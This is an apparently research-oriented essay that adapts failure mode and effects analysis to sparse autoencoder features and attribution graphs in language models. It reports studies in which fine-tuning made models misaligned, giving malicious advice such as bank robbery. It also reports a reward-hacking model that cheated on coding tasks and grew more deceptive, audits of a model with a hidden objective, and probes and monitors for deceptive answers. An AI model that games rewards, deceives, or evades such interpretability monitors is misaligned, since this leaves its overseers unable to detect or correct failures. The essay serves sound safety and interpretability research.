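Keeping only the features that recur across training runs makes the list of components more stable but less complete. Suppose a dangerous concept gets its own feature in 40% of runs. A rule that keeps only features found in 95% of runs would drop it. An analyst who instead kept every feature from five runs would include it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, but would also keep thousands of features that may never appear again. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in none of the others, so this longer list would keep growing with every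 run.

Recurrence also doesn't show that a feature's label is correct, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so the "starts with S" feature could return in every run and fail to activate on "short" each time. Checking for recurrence can still expose one kind of illusion. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, features still received plausible labels, but few of the features were stable.

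### Taking subspaces as items

Where individual directions rotate from run to run, an analyst could list their shared subspace as the item. This would fully solve the problem in the example of the plane, because the plane is the same in both runs. The failure modes would then describe changes in a point's position within the plane. Listing subspaces also suits concepts that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week.

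The subspaces found so far are too large to serve as rows in the analysis. The unstable features in the GPT-2 experiment spread over the equivalent of about 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, and nobody could write one function for a row that covers more than half a layer. The analyst would need to divide the space into small subspaces that each have a function and reappear when training is repeated. Gerasimov and colleagues leave recovering identifiable features within such regions to future work. A subspace also has no single strength to watch, so a monitor would need a rule for deciding which positions within it are dangerous.

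### Freezing one dictionary

The analyst can also choose one dictionary, store it permanently, and treat it as the engineering drawing of record. "Feature 6510 of this dictionary at layer 3" then always refers to the same direction, and different teams can compare their findings about it. Engineers already fix much of their numbering by convention. The analyst has to store the encoder as well as the directions, since Nelson and colleagues showed that the directions alone may not determine which features are active.

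An analyst who freezes a dictionary can no longer claim that its list of features describes the network independently of the method. Unlike the parts in a drawing of a pump, which exist whether or not anyone draws them, the features in a frozen dictionary depend partly on the seed and the chosen size. The dictionary also leaves out features that a different run would have found, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, and makes any gaps from absorption permanent. The analyst can still use it to record failures that experiments confirm on the network itself, but cannot claim that it covers them all.

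### After fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a network, training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This can change the weights in every layer, so the whole network may count as redesigned and need a new FMEA.

A frozen dictionary stays the same, but it may fit the new activations less well. If fine-tuning rotates the direction for a concept by 30 degrees, the concept has 87% of its former strength along the old direction. A quarter of its squared length falls outside that direction and ends up in the reconstruction error or in other features. A concept that the network learns during fine-tuning has no feature of its own. An analyst can detect some of these changes by running the old SAE on the new activations and looking for inputs where the reconstruction error has grown.

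The old rows can be wrong even when the old features still fit the network with low error. Fine-tuning could leave the direction for "dangerous request" unchanged but alter the later layers so that they no longer use it to trigger a refusal. The entries for the feature's function and end effect would then be wrong, so the analyst has to repeat the experiments behind them.

When the analyst trains a new dictionary on the fine-tuned network, the seed alone can change more than half the list of features. If 35% of the features match, the analyst can't tell how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning without also comparing two seeds on the original network. Starting the new SAE from the old dictionary would avoid the random start, but the features might not keep their numbers, since some of the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues had pooled became less reproducible after brief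 further training. The analyst would need to match every old feature with its successor before copying its row in the FMEA.

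## What it means for a feature to fail

A row from an old worksheet is worth copying only if its function column was correct. An engineer takes a relief valve's function from the specification, which someone wrote before the valve was built. A researcher, or more often another language model, guesses a learned feature's function after training by reading the texts on which the feature is most active and writing a short description of what they have in common.

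*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "references to coffee" that is active on the token "coff", which begins both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". Forcing the feature to a negative value stopped the model from writing "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral.

An analyst could enter this in the worksheet as a misfire, because a coffee feature was active on a text about burial. The analyst could also decide that the feature represents the letters "coff", in which case it worked and the label was wrong. Watching when the feature is active can't settle the matter, because the encoder always gives the same result for the same activation. As with the valve that opens at 60 psig, the answer depends on what the rest of the system needs from the part. The funeral sentence favours the second reading, since the later layers evidently relied on the feature to produce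 "coffin". The analyst would then correct the label in the worksheet, whereas a misfire would call for a change to the network.

Harm can also occur when a feature's label is correct and the feature is active on the right inputs. To predict the next line of a crime novel, a network needs some representation of how villains talk. If a chatbot starts to talk like a villain, the feature representing this will be active, and its label will accurately describe the chatbot's answers. The feature has not misfired, but the user still gets the kind of advice a villain would give. Researchers at OpenAI found something very close to this.

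### Persona features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside the model.

They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts and a second model that graded the answers for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for quick ways to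 get money, a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find the features involved, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They ran the 44 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. They then steered the original model with each of these features by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation at every token. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

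Feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. The web texts that activate it most are mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds strongly to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the subjects they examined. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or mockery. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors.

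Wang and colleagues suggest that the network learns many characters from its original training text, including immoral ones. Strengthening an immoral character makes wrong answers more probable, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning. Such a character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model becomes misaligned on other subjects. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partially replicates the result on two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where features for villains and gaslighting became stronger.

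OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features that became weaker. The one that weakened most is especially active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Strengthening it in the misaligned models brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1%. However, many features that could repair a misaligned model had little effect when the researchers subtracted them from the original one. An analyst who disabled these features one at a time in a healthy model could conclude that they hardly matter.

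### A worksheet row for a feature

Once an analyst has stated a feature's function, the typical failure conditions in MIL-STD-1629A are fairly easy to adapt to that feature. The examples for intermittent operation and failure to stop are hypothetical.

| Condition in the standard | Equivalent for a feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature operation | Active on the wrong input | The toxic persona feature, in answers to ordinary requests |
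| Failure to operate when required | Inactive although the concept is present | The "starts with S" feature, on the word "short" |
| Intermittent operation | Active on some wordings of a request but not others | A feature for dangerous requests that misses some paraphrases |
| Failure to stop | Active after the concept has gone | A villain feature that stays active after a role-play ends |
| Loss of output during operation | Active at first, then inactive too early | A refusal signal that disappears before the answer |
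| Degraded output | Active but too weak | The assistant feature after fine-tuning on bad advice |

The refusal signal comes from work on reasoning models described in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). Researchers used a classifier to read the model's activations and found a strong tendency to refuse that dropped sharply during the reasoning, before the model began its answer. The signal is a direction they trained the classifier to find, not an SAE feature, but it fails in the same way.

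An analyst should average a feature's activation over a passage before calling the feature intermittent. The toxic persona feature, for example, is often most active on tokens that don't show anything toxic. A feature can also look too weak because the SAE understates its strength. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) took an SAE with a penalty on feature strengths, kept its choice of active features and refitted their strengths, which rose by 22.5% on average.

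The row below is for the toxic persona feature. It uses the same columns as the row for the relief valve.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification number | Feature 10 in Wang and colleagues' ranking |
| Item | "Toxic persona" feature, middle layer of GPT-4o |
| Function | Represents the speech of immoral characters; should be inactive when the assistant advises a user |
| Failure mode | Premature operation: active in ordinary answers |
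| Causes | Fine-tuning on wrong advice or insecure code |
| Operational mode | Chat, after fine-tuning |
| Local effect | The activation has a larger component along the feature's direction |
| Next higher effect | Unknown |
| End effect | Malicious or illegal advice on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning |
| Detection | Average activation on 44 fixed prompts, compared with the model before fine-tuning |
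| Compensating provisions | Subtract the direction; fine-tune again on correct answers |
| Severity | I if a user could die from following the advice |
| Remarks | Test the label on new texts; nine other features have similar effects |

Wang and colleagues measured enough to fill in the failure mode, causes, end effect, detection and compensating provisions. They did not trace how the feature affects later layers, and they say that understanding this may require work on circuits. The analyst has to supply the second half of the function and the severity by deciding what a chatbot is for. The identification number is provisional, because 10 is the feature's rank in one comparison. A lasting worksheet would need to identify the feature by its position in a stored dictionary.

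The entry for compensating provisions is well supported. After 35 short training steps on correct code, 0.1% of the misaligned code model's answers were still misaligned. With correct health advice instead of correct code, 0.5% were.

The detection entry may be the most valuable. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct training data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% wrong answers, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests.

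### Working backwards from a known failure

Wang and colleagues worked from the effect back to the item, the reverse of an FMEA. They already knew that the models were misaligned, had prompts that revealed it, and could compare each model with its state before brief fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this made the audit relatively easy.

They also tried ranking the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An analyst could have found them by reading 100 labels, though the steering tests that showed their effect still needed the prompts. However, some models became mildly misaligned and incoherent after fine-tuning on text written by people, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. A monitor that tracked only this feature would probably have missed them.

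The search could also overlook features because it tested only the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that these need not be the features that cause the behaviour. Their alternative needs only one model. For a bad answer, they estimate how much each feature contributed at each token of the prompt:

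contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The feature's direction is d, the activation is a, the average activation over many prompts is ā, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to the activation. Suppose that moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation lies 3 units further along d than average. Removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.6, making the answer about 45% less probable. The researchers calculate the same quantity for a good answer to the same prompt, subtract it, and average over many pairs of answers. The estimate is reliable only if g stays roughly constant over the distance removed.

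They used 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the 100 features ranked highest by this measure included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 whose activation increased most. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. An FMEA can list two end effects for one item, but an analyst would have had trouble guessing either from the feature's label.

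### How far to trust a label

Dupre la Tour and Mossing named this feature "provocative" based on three sources of evidence. The output tokens closest to its direction include "outrage" and "screaming". GPT-5 summarised the web texts that activate it most as long political arguments, and described the model's answers when steered with the feature as provocative and aggressive. An analyst who had read only the web texts would have written "political argument" in the function column.

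Researchers usually test labels automatically. In one common test, a language model sees a feature's label and several texts with highlighted tokens, and judges which highlights mark places where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on SAEs for the Pythia language models and for copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained network. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred. The test separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

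The random networks' labels may well have been accurate. Their features tended to be active on one or a few specific tokens, and a label such as "the word 'river'" is easy to write and check. In the trained networks, features in later layers depended less on single tokens. A high score therefore shows that the label predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the network learned to use the feature for anything, so an analyst could fill in the function column for a feature that has no function.

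*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. One baseline fixed every direction in the dictionary at its random starting value. Another let the directions move during training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. A third fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determined in advance which inputs would activate each feature. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the baselines came close to matching fully trained SAEs.

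| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated test of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results only that the usual scores aren't enough to certify a dictionary. The results don't show that trained features are meaningless, because the second baseline could still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to some unrelated concept, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

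Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a feature's label as weakly supported if it relies only on selected texts that activate the feature, and better supported if it predicts activity on new texts. The strongest support comes from testing the label on counterexamples and near misses, such as "coffin" for a coffee feature. Researchers don't always test labels this way before relying on them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes taking the 200 features with the largest increases in each subject, then choosing by hand those whose descriptions mention things like jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. This could exclude a feature labelled "political argument" even if it strongly affects the model.

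### Whether a test shows what the feature does

A direction can match a concept perfectly even though its feature is never active on that concept. In an earlier example, a single neuron stored two concepts, one as 1 and the other as −1. An SAE can represent both with one direction, but its encoder turns negative measurements into zero, so the feature is active only for the first concept. A researcher who compares directions and ignores the sign will find a perfect match for both.

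Bal looked for such cases in a toy network that represents 22 known concepts well. In a well-tuned SAE, all 22 had a matching feature, with a cosine of at least 0.9 to the concept's direction, but two of these features were inert, meaning they were never active when the concept was present. In a poorly tuned SAE, 18 concepts had a matching feature, and three of those features were inert. In the abstract, Bal gives an inert rate of up to 77% for features that pass the threshold, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 concept-feature pairs, including pairs below the threshold. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching feature, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those features was inert.

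The numbers are small, and Bal worked alone, mostly with synthetic data, so the rates are weak evidence about large models. The mechanism still matters for an FMEA. In the toy network, forcing an inert feature to a negative value reliably produced the second concept, although the feature was never active on it. An analyst who tested the feature only by steering would record a strong effect and might then install a monitor that could never raise an alarm. Running texts that contain the concept through the encoder would reveal the problem with almost no effort.

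Interventions can also mislead in the other direction, by changing the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. A small calculation can illustrate an example by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the answer. The network normally computes its answer elsewhere.

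A researcher now tests the direction (0.71, 0.71). The activation with the concept is (1, 0), which measures 0.71 along this direction, and the one without it is (−1, 0), which measures −0.71. To transplant the concept, the researcher raises the second activation's measurement to 0.71 by adding 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and because the second number has moved from 0 to 1, the answer changes as predicted. The researcher appears to have found where the network stores and uses the concept, but the network never uses this route without the intervention.

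The evidence for the toxic persona feature is stronger than a single edit would provide, because the feature also becomes more active without any intervention when a model is misaligned. But the steering tests alone can't show that misaligned models produce their answers through the same mechanism as steered ones. In the follow-up on assistant features, OpenAI added a direction scaled to 0.4 times the activation's typical length, which may push the network outside its normal range. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing such an edit with others of equal size and using values that occur naturally. They also warn against replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction during the edit, because that also removes the reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues avoided this by adding the direction to the original activation.

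### Features and linear classifiers as detectors

The detection column needs something that raises an alarm when the failure occurs. The standard alternative to a learned feature is a linear classifier, often called a probe, which researchers train on activations from labelled examples. It computes

score = w · x + b

and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. A feature in a ReLU SAE uses the same calculation to decide whether it is active. The difference is that a classifier's weights w and threshold b come from examples of the hazard, while a feature's come from the goal of reconstructing all activations with few features. For a hazard with plenty of labelled examples, one would expect the classifier to win.

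Probes usually do better than single features, and on the chess models they identified properties of the board far better. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which SAEs did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and link them to a shift at Google DeepMind towards more pragmatic methods. Korznikov and colleagues list two of the best-known negative results, the ones Google DeepMind researchers published in March 2025, and AxBench, a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts.

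Some studies have favoured SAEs, but the result can depend on how strong the baseline is. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one positive result on Gemma compared SAE classifiers with a classifier that saw only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let an ordinary classifier combine information from all the tokens, the apparent advantage of the SAE classifiers shrank.

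Directions computed directly from activations can also work better than SAE features for compensating for a failure. In a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent built from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

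When a failure is rare, even a very good probe can raise mostly false alarms. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 1 answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones. Such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. Analysts would need a second check before acting on an alarm.

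The advantage of features is that an analyst can find them without labelled examples of the hazard. Wang and colleagues learned from the ranking that a villain's way of speaking was involved, and didn't have to guess it beforehand. An analyst could use features early in an FMEA, while still listing failure modes, and then train a classifier to detect each one.

Audits of models with planted flaws would be the most direct test of this idea. Seth and Sankarapu describe one in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and several teams tried to find it. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. Since the teams differed in their data as well as their tools, the comparison can't show how much the features contributed. Seth and Sankarapu add that under current regulations, independent auditors don't have the access to weights and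 activations that such methods require.

### Regions of activation space as failure modes

Analysts can also look for failure modes in activations without identifying any parts. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, did this with a network that recognised handwritten digits. The network classified 99.05% of clean images correctly, but only 40.45% after the researchers flipped a random quarter of the pixels.

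For each of 20,000 clean and corrupted images, they recorded 9,472 activations, the correct digit and the probability the network gave it. They sorted the images into overlapping ranges by these probabilities and a few other quantities, clustered images with similar activations within each range, and connected clusters that shared images. They then divided the graph into groups with similar error rates. Any group with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05% counted as a failure mode.

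This gave 39 failure modes, and repeating the procedure on five different portions of the data gave between 37 and 41. Three of the 39 groups contain images of a 5 that the network tended to read as an 8, but their activation patterns differ. Carlsson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each group. When a new image resembled a group, they replaced the network's answer with that group's correct digit. On 10,000 new images with the same kind of corruption, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 60.5%.

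In FMEA terms, each region is a failure mode with its own detector and a compensating provision, and the analyst never needs to label a direction or decide what a part is for. The approach suits a functional analysis, where "reads a 5 as an 8" is a way for the system's output to fail. It requires examples of the failure and the right answer to each, which are easy to get for digits and much harder for advice to a patient. The groups in the training data included only about 62% of the corrupted images, and a different kind of damage could produce failures outside all of them. The number of groups was similar each time, but they may not have been the same groups. An engineer also can't tell from a region which earlier computation moved the activation there, or what to repair.

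## Circuits and attribution graphs as diagrams of how failures spread

To find the computation that moved an activation into a bad region, an analyst needs a diagram of how the network's parts affect one another. The worksheet row for the toxic persona feature has "Unknown" under next higher effect because finding that effect also requires such a diagram. A transformer's block diagram connects nearly every part to every later part, so a useful diagram has to show which connections matter for a given behaviour and how strongly. Interpretability researchers draw such diagrams and call them circuits and attribution graphs.

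### What a circuit is and how researchers test one

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers believe carries out one task. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the term first meant a part of the network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose connections are the weights between them. Many researchers now use it for any set of components linked by a measured effect.

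*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from learned features to explain subject-verb agreement. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a network should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A circuit for this might contain a feature for plural subjects, another that marks the end of the phrase "to the cabinet", and a third that promotes plural verbs. Researchers can score the behaviour as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and ablate parts of the network to test the circuit.

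- Faithfulness: does the circuit reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated?
- Completeness: does the behaviour disappear when only the circuit is ablated?
- Minimality: does every member of the circuit make a difference?

The usual formula for the first test is

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full network − score with nothing)

Suppose the full network scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.6, and the network with every unit ablated scores 0. The circuit is then 90% faithful. If the network still scores 1 after the researchers ablate the circuit, a quarter of the preference remains, so the circuit is incomplete.

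Completeness matters most for an FMEA, because a failure can spread along a route that the circuit omits, and the analyst would then record the wrong end effect. High faithfulness doesn't rule this out, as the example shows. The faithfulness score is also usually an average over many sentences, so a circuit can be 90% faithful overall and still fail on some of them.

The result also depends on how a unit is ablated. Researchers can set it to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes in another sentence. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes of this sort. This is unsurprising to a reliability engineer, since a valve stuck shut and a valve stuck half open are different failure modes with different effects. An analyst would have to say which failure mode the ablation imitates.

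The identity condition has better support. Ameisen and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that many published circuit analyses hold up across training stages and model sizes.

### Building an attribution graph

For a single input, an attribution graph shows how much each learned feature contributed to later features and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed their version on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their procedure has six steps.

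1. Replace the neurons. The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder copies an activation at one place, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one.
2. Add the errors. At each layer and position, they compute the difference between the true output of the neurons and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed number. Each of these differences becomes an error node.
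3. Freeze the attention. They hold the fractions that each attention head uses to mix information at the values they had on this input. They do the same for normalisation, a step that rescales activations.
4. Compute the contributions. The thresholds of the features are now the only nonlinear steps left, so the contribution of one feature to another is a product: (strength of the source) × (weight from source to target). The contributions that reach a feature add up to the number that the encoder compares with its threshold.
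5. Prune. They drop the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output.
6. Intervene. They change features in the original network and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Step 2 is necessary because the transcoder alone doesn't reliably reproduce the original model's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's on about half of these prompts.

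Step 5 requires measuring influence along paths with several links. Researchers turn the contributions that reach each node into shares, ignoring signs, and multiply the shares along a path. If half of what reaches the output comes from feature F, and a fifth of what reaches F comes from feature E, E has an influence of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 along that path. E's total influence is the sum over all its paths. With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

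In one example, the model completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. One path through the graph estimates the rough size of the sum, and another combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. This is close to the kind of failure description used in an FMEA, with one failed item, one path that carries the failure, and another path that still works. But this reasoning predicts the digits only approximately. It suggests that reversing "ends in 9" would give 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

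Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. Birardi and Paulo mention a report that an experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt.

### A hallucination as a chain of effects

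Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they invent facts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps explain when this happens. Features that represent "can't answer" are active by default, and features for known entities, such as a famous person's name, suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked about Michael Jordan, but it has no known-entity features for the made-up "Michael Batkin", so the "can't answer" features stay active.

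To illustrate how this could go wrong, suppose a default path contributes +3 to a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 0, and a known-name feature contributes −4 when it is active.

| Question | Default path | Known name | Total | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a stranger | +3 | 0 | 3 | Active |
| About a famous athlete's sport | +3 | −4 | −1 | Inactive, and the model recalls the fact |
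| About a famous athlete's school teacher | +3 | −4 | −1 | Inactive, but there is no fact to recall |

In the last line, the name is familiar enough to switch off the default, and the model makes up a teacher. An analyst could write the chain in the worksheet like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Known-entity features |
| Failure mode | Active although the network can't supply the fact in question |
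| Cause | The name is common in the training text, but the fact is rare or absent |
| Local effect | A large negative contribution to the "can't answer" features |
| Next higher effect | The "can't answer" features stay inactive, and the model goes on to answer |
| End effect | The user receives an invented fact, stated as if it were true |

The next-higher-effect column now has a real entry. The row also has the same problem as the coffee feature, because the name is familiar and so the known-entity feature has worked as labeled. The analyst could instead make "can't answer" the item, with "failure to operate when required" as the failure mode and the known-entity feature as the cause. MIL-STD-1629A allows either version, since a broken spring is a failure mode in one table and a cause in another. The diagram shows that both rows describe the same event.

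An ordinary attribution graph would not show this failure, however, because it includes only active features and the failure here is a feature staying inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. That works when the analyst already suspects what is missing. For other cases, they suggest ablating features one at a time and looking for inactive features that turn on as a result. Two of the standard's typical failure conditions, "failure to operate when required" and "loss of output during operation", leave an item inactive, so an analyst who relies on the ordinary graph will tend to miss them.

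Independent experiments support the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

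They also found that the directions disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. An attribution graph with frozen attention can't include that route, so the local effect listed in the table above is probably incomplete.

### What the error nodes absorb

The modified network in an attribution graph gives exactly the original output on the input researchers built it for. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because each error node is the true value minus the transcoder's prediction, and adding it back gives the true value however bad the prediction was. A transcoder with random weights would match just as well, with nearly everything in the error nodes.

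In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared the modified network's predictions, with and without error nodes, to those of the original, Llama-2-7B, on ten samples. The average KL divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them, which is so high that the two sets of predictions have practically nothing in common. The test was small. Larger transcoders should do better, since these had only 4,096 features per layer, the same as the width of the model's residual stream.

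The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input to the output through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that comes from features, with more weight for influential nodes. It is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features, the completeness score is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence travels two steps without passing through an error node. In a representative graph by Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt.

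Diagrams that people can read have lower replacement scores. Birardi and Paulo examined a hand-labelled graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which sorts 21 features into five named groups. Its replacement score is 0.30, so 70% of the influence runs outside those groups. Their automatic method sorted 458 features into eight named groups and scored 0.53.

Error nodes make failures hard to trace because they have no incoming connections. If an upstream fault changes what the transcoder fails to capture, the graph doesn't show the connection. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model refuses a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin. They note that such a prompt is unlike the transcoder's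 training text. Attackers write unusual prompts on purpose, so the graph may be least informative for the inputs that a safety analyst most needs to examine.

### How far the predicted effects hold

An engineer can check a block diagram against what happens when a real part breaks. Researchers can test an attribution graph similarly by making the same change in the original network and in the modified network from which the graph comes, then comparing the effects. One layer after the change, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the effects in the two networks, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. The direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes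 the errors in size.

An analyst could therefore use the graph with some confidence for the next higher effect, but with much less for the end effect. The end effect is easier to measure directly, by ablating the feature in the original network and reading the output. The graph helps the analyst choose which features to ablate, because its influence scores predicted the effect of ablation on the output better than a feature's strength or its direct connection to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72.

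The published checks are also more lenient than a test of one failed part. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and reversed their sign instead of switching them off. They tried the change at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. These checks can confirm that a path exists, but they don't measure the effect of a single feature becoming somewhat too weak.

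Cross-layer features can also distort the diagram by shortening it. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but if the original network passes the information along step by step, the diagram has no node for a failure partway through.

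### What frozen attention leaves out

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because it takes the attention pattern as given. In small models, researchers know the mechanism: an attention head attends to the word that followed the previous "Aunt".

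Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" leads to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A safety analyst studying a model that picks the wrong drug from a list would have the same problem.

Later methods partly fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain an attention pattern by the pairs of features that produce it, and add these explanations to the attribution graph. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that the method doesn't divide attention layers into functional units, which can be spread over several heads. They decompose the network's weights instead of its activations.

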